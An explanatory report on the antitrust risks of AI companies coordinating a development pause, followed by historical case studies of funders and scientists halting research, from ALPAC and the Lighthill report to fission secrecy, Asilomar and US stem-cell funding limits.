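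Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer stop work on a model when it fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then stop work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself, but much more if they sign a contract with one another. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another's work. The terms that make a pause effective, such as monitoring and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement.

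A race to the top carries less antitrust risk than an agreement between companies. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to support a claim of conspiracy. A company that copies a competitor's evaluators or waiting period for its own reasons is therefore in a safer legal position than one that promises to match them in exchange for something.

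The companies' public statements in September blurred that distinction. On the 18th, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the consumers relied on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers argue that the companies showed they knew the legal risk by asking for a waiver.

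The consumers who are suing may struggle to prove a binding agreement, since Google's researchers pressed ahead and each company endorsed something different. But the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. They want triple damages, and Felstead expects that the prospect of years in court would make any company's lawyers cautious.

Opponents of a waiver worry that companies would use it to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies would struggle to afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants, while Anthropic easily could. Both objections have some force, because a slowdown could protect the leading companies' market share even if it also protected the public.

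Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead, too, would like the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would allow. However, guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. The European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin notes, and its nearest substitute covers only sustainability agreements.

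Felstead thinks that a law requiring developers to stop at defined capability levels would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. Amodei asked for a similar law in November, although his would slow development without stopping it.

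## Have funders and managers ever stopped a line of AI research?

A funder that pays for most of a field can cut off many groups at once, so its decisions should cause longer delays than those of a company that pauses alone, which takes no money away from its rivals. In the 1960s and early 1970s, a few public agencies and large companies paid for most AI research in the United States and Britain, and historians link four declines in the field to decisions or publications from those years. Some work stopped in each case, but much of it was already in trouble, and some continued in places where the decision-maker had no power.

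### Machine translation after the ALPAC report

The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation (NSF) began paying for research on machine translation in the 1950s, mainly to read Russian science. In 1964, at their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman, John Pierce, was a research manager at Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone company AT&T. Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC* that two other members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

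In *Language and Machines* (1966), a National Academy of Sciences committee judged machine translation mainly as something the government might buy. It reported that the government spent about $13 million a year on translation and had no shortage of translators. One official service had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 in an average month. That service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, while the Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine translations that people had corrected, and science editors generally thought these were worse. In a test on physics papers, people who read uncorrected machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

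The NSF responded by telling researchers it would not renew their grants, according to Roberts and Zarechnak (1974), in *Mechanical Translation*. In 1964 the NSF was supporting nine institutions, and the Defense Department was spending nearly $2.5 million a year. By the autumn of 1970 the whole federal government supported five projects. Slocum (1985), in *A Survey of Machine Translation*, counted three in 1973 and none by late 1975. Apart from a small grant to the University of Texas later in the decade, the government funded no other work in the field for about 20 years.

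The agencies cut more than ALPAC had asked them to. The committee wanted them to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science in its own right. Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for four or five centres. Another Academy committee sent his estimate to the NSF because it feared that agencies would use the report as a reason to stop everything. Slocum (1985) recorded that spending on computational linguistics did fall.

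The report also influenced people who received no American money. Hood Roberts, ALPAC's former executive secretary, was surprised that other countries cut their programmes or thought about doing so, because the committee had considered only the needs of English-speaking countries. Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about".

However, the decline had started before the report. The universities of Washington and Michigan ended their projects in 1962, and Harvard did so in 1964. Georgetown University, whose system the committee criticised by name, received no funding after 1963. According to the Academy's own figures, Air Force support fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962. It recovered to just over $2 million in 1964, but the Defense Department's total then fell by nearly three-fifths in one year. The committee was still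 at work then, so officials may have been waiting for its advice. These totals are also imprecise, since Hutchins believes that much of the Air Force money paid for computer equipment.

Researchers also had doubts about machine translation. Victor Yngve, who led the project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1964 that the work had reached a "semantic barrier" because a machine could not translate well without understanding the text. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, thought ALPAC's conclusion was not strictly justified but called the funding cut timely, since the existing programmes had largely reached the limits of their methods.

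Work continued where people still needed translations. The government of Canada, which has two official languages, had funded a group at the University of Montreal since 1965, and by 1977 the group's METEO system was translating the country's weather forecasts into French. Researchers at Grenoble in France kept working on Russian. Peter Toma, formerly of Georgetown, founded a company to develop a system called Systran, which the US Air Force installed in 1970. The Air Force was one of the agencies that had commissioned ALPAC, and it kept using machine translation while the government was abandoning research on it. Scientists at Oak Ridge, an American nuclear laboratory, were still using Georgetown's old system in 1979 because they found a poor translation right away more useful than a good one a month later.

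These projects also give some idea of what American researchers might have achieved with more money. After METEO, the Montreal group tried to translate aircraft maintenance manuals. By Slocum's figures, machine translation cost 16 Canadian cents a word, including 10 for correction, while human translation cost 12, including 4 for correction. The government cancelled the project in 1981. The Grenoble group translated 400,000 words before abandoning its first design in 1971. Both groups had kept their funding after 1966 and still found the general problem too hard, which suggests that ALPAC delayed good machine translation by much less than 20 years. The comparison isn't perfect, because both groups were small and might have learned from a larger American effort.

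### Speech recognition at Bell Labs

Pierce had only advised the government about translation, but at Bell Labs he had authority over research. In 1952 the laboratory had built a machine that recognised spoken digits. In October 1969 Pierce published a letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. "Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous," he wrote, as quoted by the engineering society IEEE (2021). He compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea, according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*.

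Pierce's main scientific argument was that people hear much less than they think they do. A native speaker can follow a conversation on a noisy train where a fluent foreigner cannot, because the native speaker guesses the missing parts. He concluded that general speech recognition would need a machine with a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also complained that researchers built one device after another without learning anything fundamental.

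According to Furui's *Whither Speech Recognition?* (2015), this judgement led Bell Labs to stop its research for several years. Pierce retired from the company in 1971. The research resumed under Fumitada Itakura, a visitor from the Japanese telephone company NTT. In 1975 he published a system that recognised about 97% of the words in a 200-word vocabulary when one person spoke them separately. By 1988 Bell Labs was working on voice dialling and the spoken entry of orders and credit card numbers, according to *Speech Recognition Research at AT&T Bell Laboratories* (1988).

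Pierce could stop the work in his own laboratory because he controlled its budget, but he had no control over the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer* (Vicens, 1969) shows on its title page that ARPA was already sponsoring such research at Stanford six months before Pierce's letter. In 1971 ARPA began a five-year programme, which cost about $15 million, to develop a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met that target in 1976. ARPA then declined to pay for a second programme and did not fund speech recognition on a similar scale again until the 1980s.

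IBM began its own programme in the early 1970s under Frederick Jelinek. His group treated the problem as one of probability. Given a sound *A*, its program looked for the sequence of words *W* that maximised

P(*A* given *W*) × P(*W*).

The first factor is the chance that a person saying those words would produce that sound, and the second is the chance that anyone would say those words at all. "A pair of shoes" and "a pear of shoes" sound the same, so only the second factor can separate them, because people hardly ever say "a pear of shoes". IBM estimated the second factor by counting how often words followed one another in large amounts of text.

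Pierce was therefore right that listeners rely on what they already know, but wrong to assume that a machine would need human intelligence to do something similar. IBM used word counts as a crude substitute. In the late 1980s, members of the IBM group applied this approach to translation, using the English and French records of the Canadian parliament. Their work revived interest in machine translation, which Pierce's committee had helped to shut down.

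Bell Labs probably lost about four years of its own research. There is little sign that the field lost as much, because ARPA expanded its support during the gap and IBM developed the more important method. Both programmes had their own money and neither depended on researchers from Bell Labs, so the work had not strictly relocated. ARPA and IBM each wanted computers that people could talk to.

### Did *Perceptrons* kill neural networks?

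No single funder or manager announced an end to research on neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory developed a network called the perceptron, with money from the US Navy and Air Force. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such networks could and could not do. The usual story is that funders read the book and withdrew their support, and that the field then disappeared until the 1980s.

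The mathematics was correct. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. Suppose it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. With weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*, it must satisfy

*a* > *t*, *b* > *t*, 0 ≤ *t* and *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

The first two conditions make *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will work. Minsky and Papert proved similar limits for larger problems, such as deciding whether all the parts of a drawing are connected.

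A network with an extra layer of units between input and output can solve the two-input problem easily. But in 1969 nobody had a good general method for training the extra layer. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending perceptrons in this way would be "sterile", but they turned out to be wrong.

*A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) follows three American groups whose histories do not fit the story that neural network research collapsed suddenly in 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried and failed to train networks with several layers in the early 1960s, then turned to adaptive filters, which use a related method to remove noise and echoes from signals. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) moved to robotics and to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules, after ARPA agreed to fund a mobile robot in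 1966. Rosenblatt spent much of the late 1960s on experiments with rats, and he died in a boating accident in 1971.

All three had changed direction before the book came out, largely because they could not solve the training problem. Minsky and Papert's results might still have influenced them, since the two had been discussing the work for several years. But the book cannot be the sole cause of decisions made in 1962 or 1966.

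In a later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) asked why so many people came to believe that the book had settled the matter. Specialists had disagreed about what its proofs meant for larger networks. In Olazaran's view, the harshest interpretation became the official one because symbolic AI was then establishing itself, with its own leaders and system for distributing money. From 1963, ARPA gave around $3 million a year to an MIT computing project that included Minsky's group. The Navy's support for Rosenblatt was much smaller, according to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*. A funder could cite the book to justify continuing what it already preferred.

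Papert (1988) mocked the standard history as a fairy tale in which he had an unflattering role, but he admitted that he and Minsky had felt some hostility towards neural networks and thought people were wasting money on them. He had an interest in playing down the damage, but Olazaran's evidence supports him on the main point.

Research continued in countries where ARPA's preferences mattered less. In Japan, Shun-ichi Amari at the University of Tokyo developed the mathematics of learning in networks, and Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for the public broadcaster NHK, published an image-recognition network called the neocognitron in 1980. In Finland, Teuvo Kohonen studied networks that store associations and later ones that organise data without human labels. In Germany, Christoph von der Malsburg modelled vision. A few Americans also continued, including Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson,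 who often worked closer to psychology and brain science than to AI.

Their work became important later. In 1989 Yann LeCun, then at Bell Labs, trained a network structured like Fukushima's to read handwritten digits. He used backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying mathematics in 1970, and Paul Werbos had proposed using it for neural networks in his 1974 Harvard thesis. The method received little attention until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated it in 1986.

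Those 12 years are the best evidence that the decline caused a delay. In a larger field, somebody would probably have seen the value of Werbos's idea sooner. But useful networks might not have followed much sooner, because the computers of 1974 could have trained only very small ones.

### British AI after the Lighthill report

In Britain one public body had far more control. The Science Research Council was the main funder of scientific research in British universities, according to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, a mathematician famous for his work on fluids, about a review of AI. Lighthill (1972) described the resulting *Lighthill Report* as a lay person's impression after two months of reading about the subject. The council published it in 1973 with comments from other scientists.

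Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He approved of much of the work on automating practical tasks, and of using computers to study the brain and behaviour. He was dismissive of the third part, which was supposed to connect the other two and consisted largely of building robots and general-purpose problem solvers.

One of Lighthill's reasons was what he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step and examines every plan, it must consider a million possibilities for six steps and ten million for seven, so a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead. He thought this had disappointed hopes in areas such as proving mathematical theorems, and that programs succeeded mainly when people gave them detailed knowledge of a particular problem.

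The historian Jon Agar has questioned how independent the review was. His *What is science for?* (2020) uses Lighthill's private papers to show that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer before he wrote the review. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls this steer "quite strong" and links it to the council's concerns about cost. Agar also argues that Lighthill applied a principle he had held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Laboratory research on robots that stacked blocks was unlikely to meet that standard.

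If Agar is right, the report served partly to justify a choice the council was already inclined to make. Lighthill plainly believed his conclusions, so the council need not have dictated them. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with him in the published comments.

A quarrel at the University of Edinburgh, the centre of British AI, also made cuts easier. Donald Michie, who led its robotics work, attracted publicity and a large share of the research posts, which departments with heavy teaching loads resented. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI flourish there by letting the university move Michie "to the sidelines". Lighthill was defending his own record, but the letter suggests that people at Edinburgh used the report to settle a local dispute as well as a scientific one.

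Histories of AI describe the slowdown in Britain as dramatic but seldom put a figure on it. Edinburgh's robot project, Freddy, lost its support. Eleven American researchers protested to Flowers in May 1973 but failed to change the outcome. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had begun an influential theorem-proving program at Edinburgh, moved to the United States that year and continued it there. Hinton completed his doctorate at Edinburgh, struggled to find funding in Britain and went to California in 1978. America therefore gained his later work on backpropagation partly because of Britain's cuts.

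Some AI research survived in Britain. Edinburgh became a leading centre for Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and David Warren wrote a fast version of it there in 1977. Researchers could do this work with a shared computer and small grants, whereas Michie's robots needed a large team and expensive equipment.

The low period lasted about ten years. In October 1982 Needham, who had supported Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a report that recommended significantly improving Edinburgh's staff and facilities. In 1983 the government launched the Alvey programme, a £350 million computing research programme that included AI. Ministers were responding to Japan's announcement of an ambitious national computing project, so foreign competition helped to reverse a decision that no British rival could challenge.

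### What made these decisions effective

The following table compares the four cases. The durations are approximate, especially for neural networks, where there was no clear start.

| Research | Who decided | Whose money they controlled | How long support stayed low | Where work continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Three US agencies, advised by ALPAC | Most American support | About 20 years | Canada, France, the Soviet Union and private companies |
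| Speech recognition | Pierce and Bell Labs | One company's research | A few years | ARPA's contractors, IBM and Japan |
| Neural networks | No single body, though ARPA favoured symbolic AI | Much of the American support for AI | About 15 years | Japan, Finland, Germany and small American groups |
| AI in Britain | Science Research Council | Most British university grants | About 10 years | The United States and some British universities |

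Support stayed low longest where one funder, or a few acting together, had paid for most of the work. In the lottery model of discovery, losing a funder has the same effect as losing a group that did all the work the funder paid for. If the funder paid for 90% of the field's work, the expected wait for a discovery becomes ten times as long.

But the effect of the American agencies' withdrawal depended on their share of the world's research, which was much smaller than their share of American research. Hutchins writes in *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* that Soviet research on translation was as vigorous as American research. If the American agencies paid for half the world's research, their withdrawal would at most have doubled the wait, provided that nobody else lost interest.

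Other funders can also fill the gap. If they replace a fraction *r* of the lost effort, the wait is multiplied by

1/(1 − *s*(1 − *r*)).

If others replace half of the effort lost when a funder with a 90% share withdraws, the increase falls from ten times to about 1.8 times. American states and private donors later did something like this when the federal government limited its funding of stem-cell research. Canada had a practical reason to keep paying for machine translation, and NHK had its own reasons to study vision. British AI researchers had few domestic alternatives to the council, so they were more likely to emigrate or change subjects.

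Disappointment with the research made all four decisions easier. Funders were cutting work that had fallen short of its researchers' predictions, and many of those researchers had already moved on, so the length of the funding gap does not by itself show how much the decisions delayed research. Without ALPAC, the agencies would probably have reduced their spending on machine translation anyway, though perhaps more slowly and without discouraging other countries. Without *Perceptrons*, researchers would still have lacked a good way to train networks with several layers.

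However, a funder that withdraws after a disappointment can prolong it, because people who might have noticed a solution leave and fewer students enter the field to replace them. This seems to have happened with backpropagation. It may also have happened in computational linguistics, where the agencies cut the basic research that ALPAC thought could eventually make machine translation possible.

The decisions also redirected research, and some of those changes outlasted the cuts. After 1966 many translation researchers stopped aiming for full automation and built tools for human translators, such as dictionaries and glossaries. ARPA's preference for symbolic AI shaped what American students learned for a generation. Neural networks became unpopular again in the 1990s, even though backpropagation was well known by then, and a small Canadian institute was among the few that supported them.

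### Could a funder do this today?

Funding had already begun to shift from public to private sources by 1985, when Slocum wrote that machine translation no longer depended on government money alone. Companies such as Siemens were paying for research because they had manuals to translate. Customers and investors provide nearly all the money for large-scale AI research in 2026. The American government spent about $20 million on machine translation in the decade before ALPAC, or roughly $200 million in today's prices. Google's parent company expected to spend about that much every nine hours on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026.

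No agency could stop language-model research now by declining to renew grants. Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who decide independently whether its models are worth the price, and its competitors have different customers and backers. A government could prohibit the research by passing a law or restricting the supply of chips, whereas the agencies that ALPAC advised needed only to stop paying for it.

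The argument that persuaded funders in the 1960s would also be harder to make today. Pierce could show that the government was paying more for worse translations. A modern committee might reasonably argue, as LeCun does, that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, but companies would still have a reason to develop them while customers found them useful.

Private investors could still withdraw all at once, because they read the same news and a few disappointing models might make many of them doubt the same research direction. ALPAC's influence on countries it had not studied shows how far a loss of confidence can spread. Companies with large revenues from other products, such as Google, could continue for some time, but those that depend on new investment would have to cut back sooner.

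Managers inside companies can stop research, as Pierce did at Bell Labs. OpenAI's leaders did this to projects that did not involve language models and to the superalignment team. A head of research doesn't have to persuade a government committee or publish a reason. As at Bell Labs, the effect on the field depends on whether another organisation wants the work and can afford it.

Funders still have power over research that nobody can sell when only a few of them pay for it. Theoretical work on AI safety, independent studies of commercial models and unfashionable approaches to machine learning all depend heavily on universities, governments and a few charitable foundations. A foundation that pays for most of the research on one of these subjects could have more influence over it than any investor has over language models. If the foundation withdrew after a few disappointing years, there might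 be no organisation like IBM or the Canadian weather service with a reason to continue the work.

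## What happened when other sciences tried to stop or restrict research?

The funders who cut early AI research mostly gave up on work that had disappointed them. In other sciences, people have tried to stop or restrict successful research because they thought it was dangerous or wrong. The results varied widely, depending on who made the decision and who else could continue the research.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

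In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium nuclei by bombarding them with neutrons. If each split nucleus released two or more neutrons, these could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might release enough energy to power or destroy a city. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about such a reaction since 1933. In February 1939 he wrote to warn Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group, that physicists might need to withhold their results from publication. Enrico Fermi, who worked with Szilard at Columbia University in New York, responded to the same idea with "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

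By the middle of March both groups had found that fission releases neutrons. The French published at once. The Columbia group had already sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, but Szilard persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay them. Szilard's friends then proposed a wider agreement. Physicists would still submit their papers, to prove who had been first, but journals would hold them back. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading American and British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

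Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. His team also feared losing the money it needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. Finally, he had read that an American group had already announced similar results. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), gives only this last reason. Weart points out that the Americans had reported a different and harmless effect.

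On 22 April *Nature* published the French team's estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research programmes. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because one team's refusal defeated an agreement that most of the other laboratories had accepted.

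A second attempt succeeded after war had begun. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper in which Turner predicted that a reactor could produce a new fissile element, later named plutonium. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that process without noticing its connection with bombs, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American journals published on fission, although the government had not ordered this.

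Breit planned to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, which limited what their authors gave up. APS News (2024) describes letters from March 1946 in which the editor of the *Physical Review* sent the papers to be printed.

The committee restricted publication, and American research on fission continued. It is uncertain how much the secrecy delayed anyone else. The German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker worked out by July 1940, without seeing Turner's paper, that a reactor might produce a new explosive element. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission. Because of this, he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

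### Did secret graphite data mislead Germany?

The best-known argument for the value of this secrecy concerns graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, should work. Columbia's George Pegram asked Fermi to keep the result secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured German graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Germany turned to heavy water, a much scarcer moderator, and never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that Fermi's result, if published, could have led the Germans to take a different approach and conceivably changed the course of the war.

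Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They translated the German reports and recalculated the measurements with modern data. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the effective size of a nucleus as a target. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could not work if its moderator's absorption cross section was above 7.8 millibarns.

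| Material | Wartime measurement | Modern estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon, Fermi (1940) | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon, Bothe (1941) | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Best German graphite | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Graphite in the first American reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Fermi seems to have been right about carbon, but Park and colleagues think he was right by mistake, because his graphite was too impure to give such a low result. Fermi and Bothe also both used a figure for how often carbon scatters neutrons that was about a fifth too low, which made absorption look higher than it was. Even after correcting Bothe's result, the German graphite's absorption was still almost at the theoretical limit, because it contained nearly five times as much boron, or its equivalent in other impurities, as the graphite in Fermi's reactor of December 1942.

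The Americans solved the problem when they found unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, in Pennsylvania. Germany had stopped receiving American coke in January 1940 and was desperately short of coke for making steel.

If Fermi had published, the Germans would have learned that the problem was their graphite, not carbon itself. But Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen discovered the boron in April 1941 anyway. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew about the impurities and judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Learning of the problem earlier might have started a search for better material, but it would not have given the Germans the coke needed to make it. Secrecy therefore probably delayed a German reactor by much less than the usual story implies. It may also have slowed an ally. Weart notes that British researchers adopted French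 refugees' view that carbon was an unlikely moderator.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He could not rule out that escaped bacteria would cause cancer, so he dropped the experiment. By itself, his decision restrained no one else. In 1973, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California found a way to insert genes into bacteria that was simpler than Berg's and had far more uses.

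Berg then sought a collective halt. In April 1974 he met seven scientists at MIT, and on 26 July they published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The moratorium covered only some of the research in this fast-moving field, as Katja Grace notes in her report on the episode, and other gene-splicing work continued.

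Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide what should come next. They replaced the moratorium with precautions that depended on the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines on this basis in June 1976. It began relaxing them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

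Several conditions helped the moratorium hold. Few laboratories had the necessary skills and materials, and their leaders mostly knew one another. American researchers who defied it would have risked their NIH grants. They also knew the halt would last only about seven months, until the conference, and they could work on permitted experiments in the meantime. Hardly anyone was losing money. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen-Boyer method in November 1974, but Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first company built on it, until 1976.

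Researchers worked harder to get around the guidelines once they were competing for a valuable result. By 1978 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. The guidelines required a maximum-security laboratory for work with the natural human gene, so Walter Gilbert's group from Harvard took its experiment to Porton Down, a British military research site, for a few weeks. Genentech and its partners won the race with a gene they had built chemically. The guidelines gave this technique an advantage because they did not restrict it in the same way.

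Critics say the Asilomar organisers left out the most dangerous use of recombinant DNA. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025), many participants were worried about biological weapons, but the organisers excluded the subject because they feared an alarmist reaction. They argued that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already dealt with it. The Soviet Union, which sent three scientists to Asilomar, had signed the convention but was planning secret weapons research with recombinant DNA. The moratorium's record of perfect compliance therefore applies only to research that other scientists could see.

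Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for considering the social consequences of their work, but objected that they alone had imposed the moratorium and lifted it. Participants at the conference also concentrated on laboratory accidents and said little about whether people should alter human genes at all.

### Human embryonic stem cells after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, so they are valuable for studying disease and perhaps for treating it. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. A company funded the work because federal law prevented the government from funding research that destroyed embryos. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing cell lines, but not on newer ones. He placed no limits on research that companies, charities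 or states paid for.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by separately counting the American and foreign papers that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, which an NIH report had identified. For comparison, it did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also began with an American breakthrough in 1998, but the policy did not apply to it.

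In simplified form, let *R* be the number of American papers for every foreign paper. Then

effect = (*R* after ÷ *R* before, for stem cells) ÷ (*R* after ÷ *R* before, for RNA interference).

Suppose *R* fell from 1 to 0.5 in stem-cell research and from 1 to 0.9 in RNA interference. The effect would be 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, so American stem-cell research would be 44% below its expected level. The comparison removes changes that affected both fields, such as the growth of Chinese science. Furman and colleagues also adjusted for the age of each paper and the year in which others cited it.

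"Growing Stem Cells" examined the limits that the United States placed on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research in 2001. It found that American work in the field was 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, but only 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the difference was no longer detectable. The fall had begun in 2001, before the limits could have affected many publications, so uncertainty after the presidential election may have caused part of it.

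Researchers at the 25 leading American universities had almost caught up soon after 2003, whereas those elsewhere recovered only partly. Rich universities could raise private money and build separate laboratories to keep that money apart from federal grants. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Americans who worked with foreign colleagues also did better, as their joint papers fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

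Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) reached a more positive conclusion in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, 34% of which had American contributors. The American share was the same in RNA interference and slightly lower in other stem-cell research, so they saw no significant overall effect.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers on these cells worldwide in the five years after Thomson's, so the worst of the American slump barely affects a total that runs to 2010. Furman and colleagues looked year by year at work that built on the early discoveries, which made the slump much easier to see.

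The policy also moved research within the United States. Five states, including California and Massachusetts, began funding it in 2005 or 2006, and their research output rose sharply while output in states without such programmes declined. Most of this money arrived after the recovery had started, so private donors and foreign partners probably contributed more to the early recovery. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opening in the wider field of regenerative medicine.

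Neither study measures how much later the world obtained any particular result. If a foreign laboratory did an experiment that an American one would otherwise have done, the American share fell even if the result was not delayed. The policy did have some effect on the work it targeted most directly, the creation of new cell lines. Vakili and colleagues cite a separate analysis showing that the American share of this research fell by about 6% relative to the country's other work on these cells.

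Stem cell research also changed direction, though the American policy was at most one cause. Shinya Yamanaka's group in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells in 2006, and human cells in 2007, into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells. Yamanaka has said he wanted to avoid destroying embryos, and Japan had its own strict rules. By the time President Barack Obama lifted the American limits in March 2009, many researchers had an alternative.

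### Weapons laboratories at Stanford and MIT

Unlike Bush's policy, which changed who paid for research, two American universities responded to student protests by changing only who owned it. In the late 1960s, students protested against the work that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory did for the military. Stanford had founded SRI in 1946 to do research under contract, and some of its contracts supported the war in Vietnam. The Instrumentation Laboratory had designed the guidance system for the Apollo Moon missions, as well as those for nuclear missiles on submarines.

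In April 1969 Stanford students occupied a campus electronics laboratory for nine days. The following month the trustees decided to give up the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which became independent in 1970 and agreed to pay the university a small share of its revenue. Stanford also ended classified research on its own campus.

MIT first tried to keep its laboratory and shift it towards civilian problems, as a review panel had recommended. Few customers wanted to pay for civilian work, and in May 1970 the university announced that it would give up the laboratory. It became an independent nonprofit, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, in July 1973. MIT kept its other large defence laboratory, Lincoln, which still does classified research.

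Most of the military work continued under new ownership. Draper's staff later designed the guidance system for the Trident missiles that American and British submarines carry today. SRI kept working for the Defense Department, and ARPA paid for the institute's mobile robot until 1972. American military research did shrink in the early 1970s, but the universities had little to do with that, because the war was winding down and Congress was cutting budgets.

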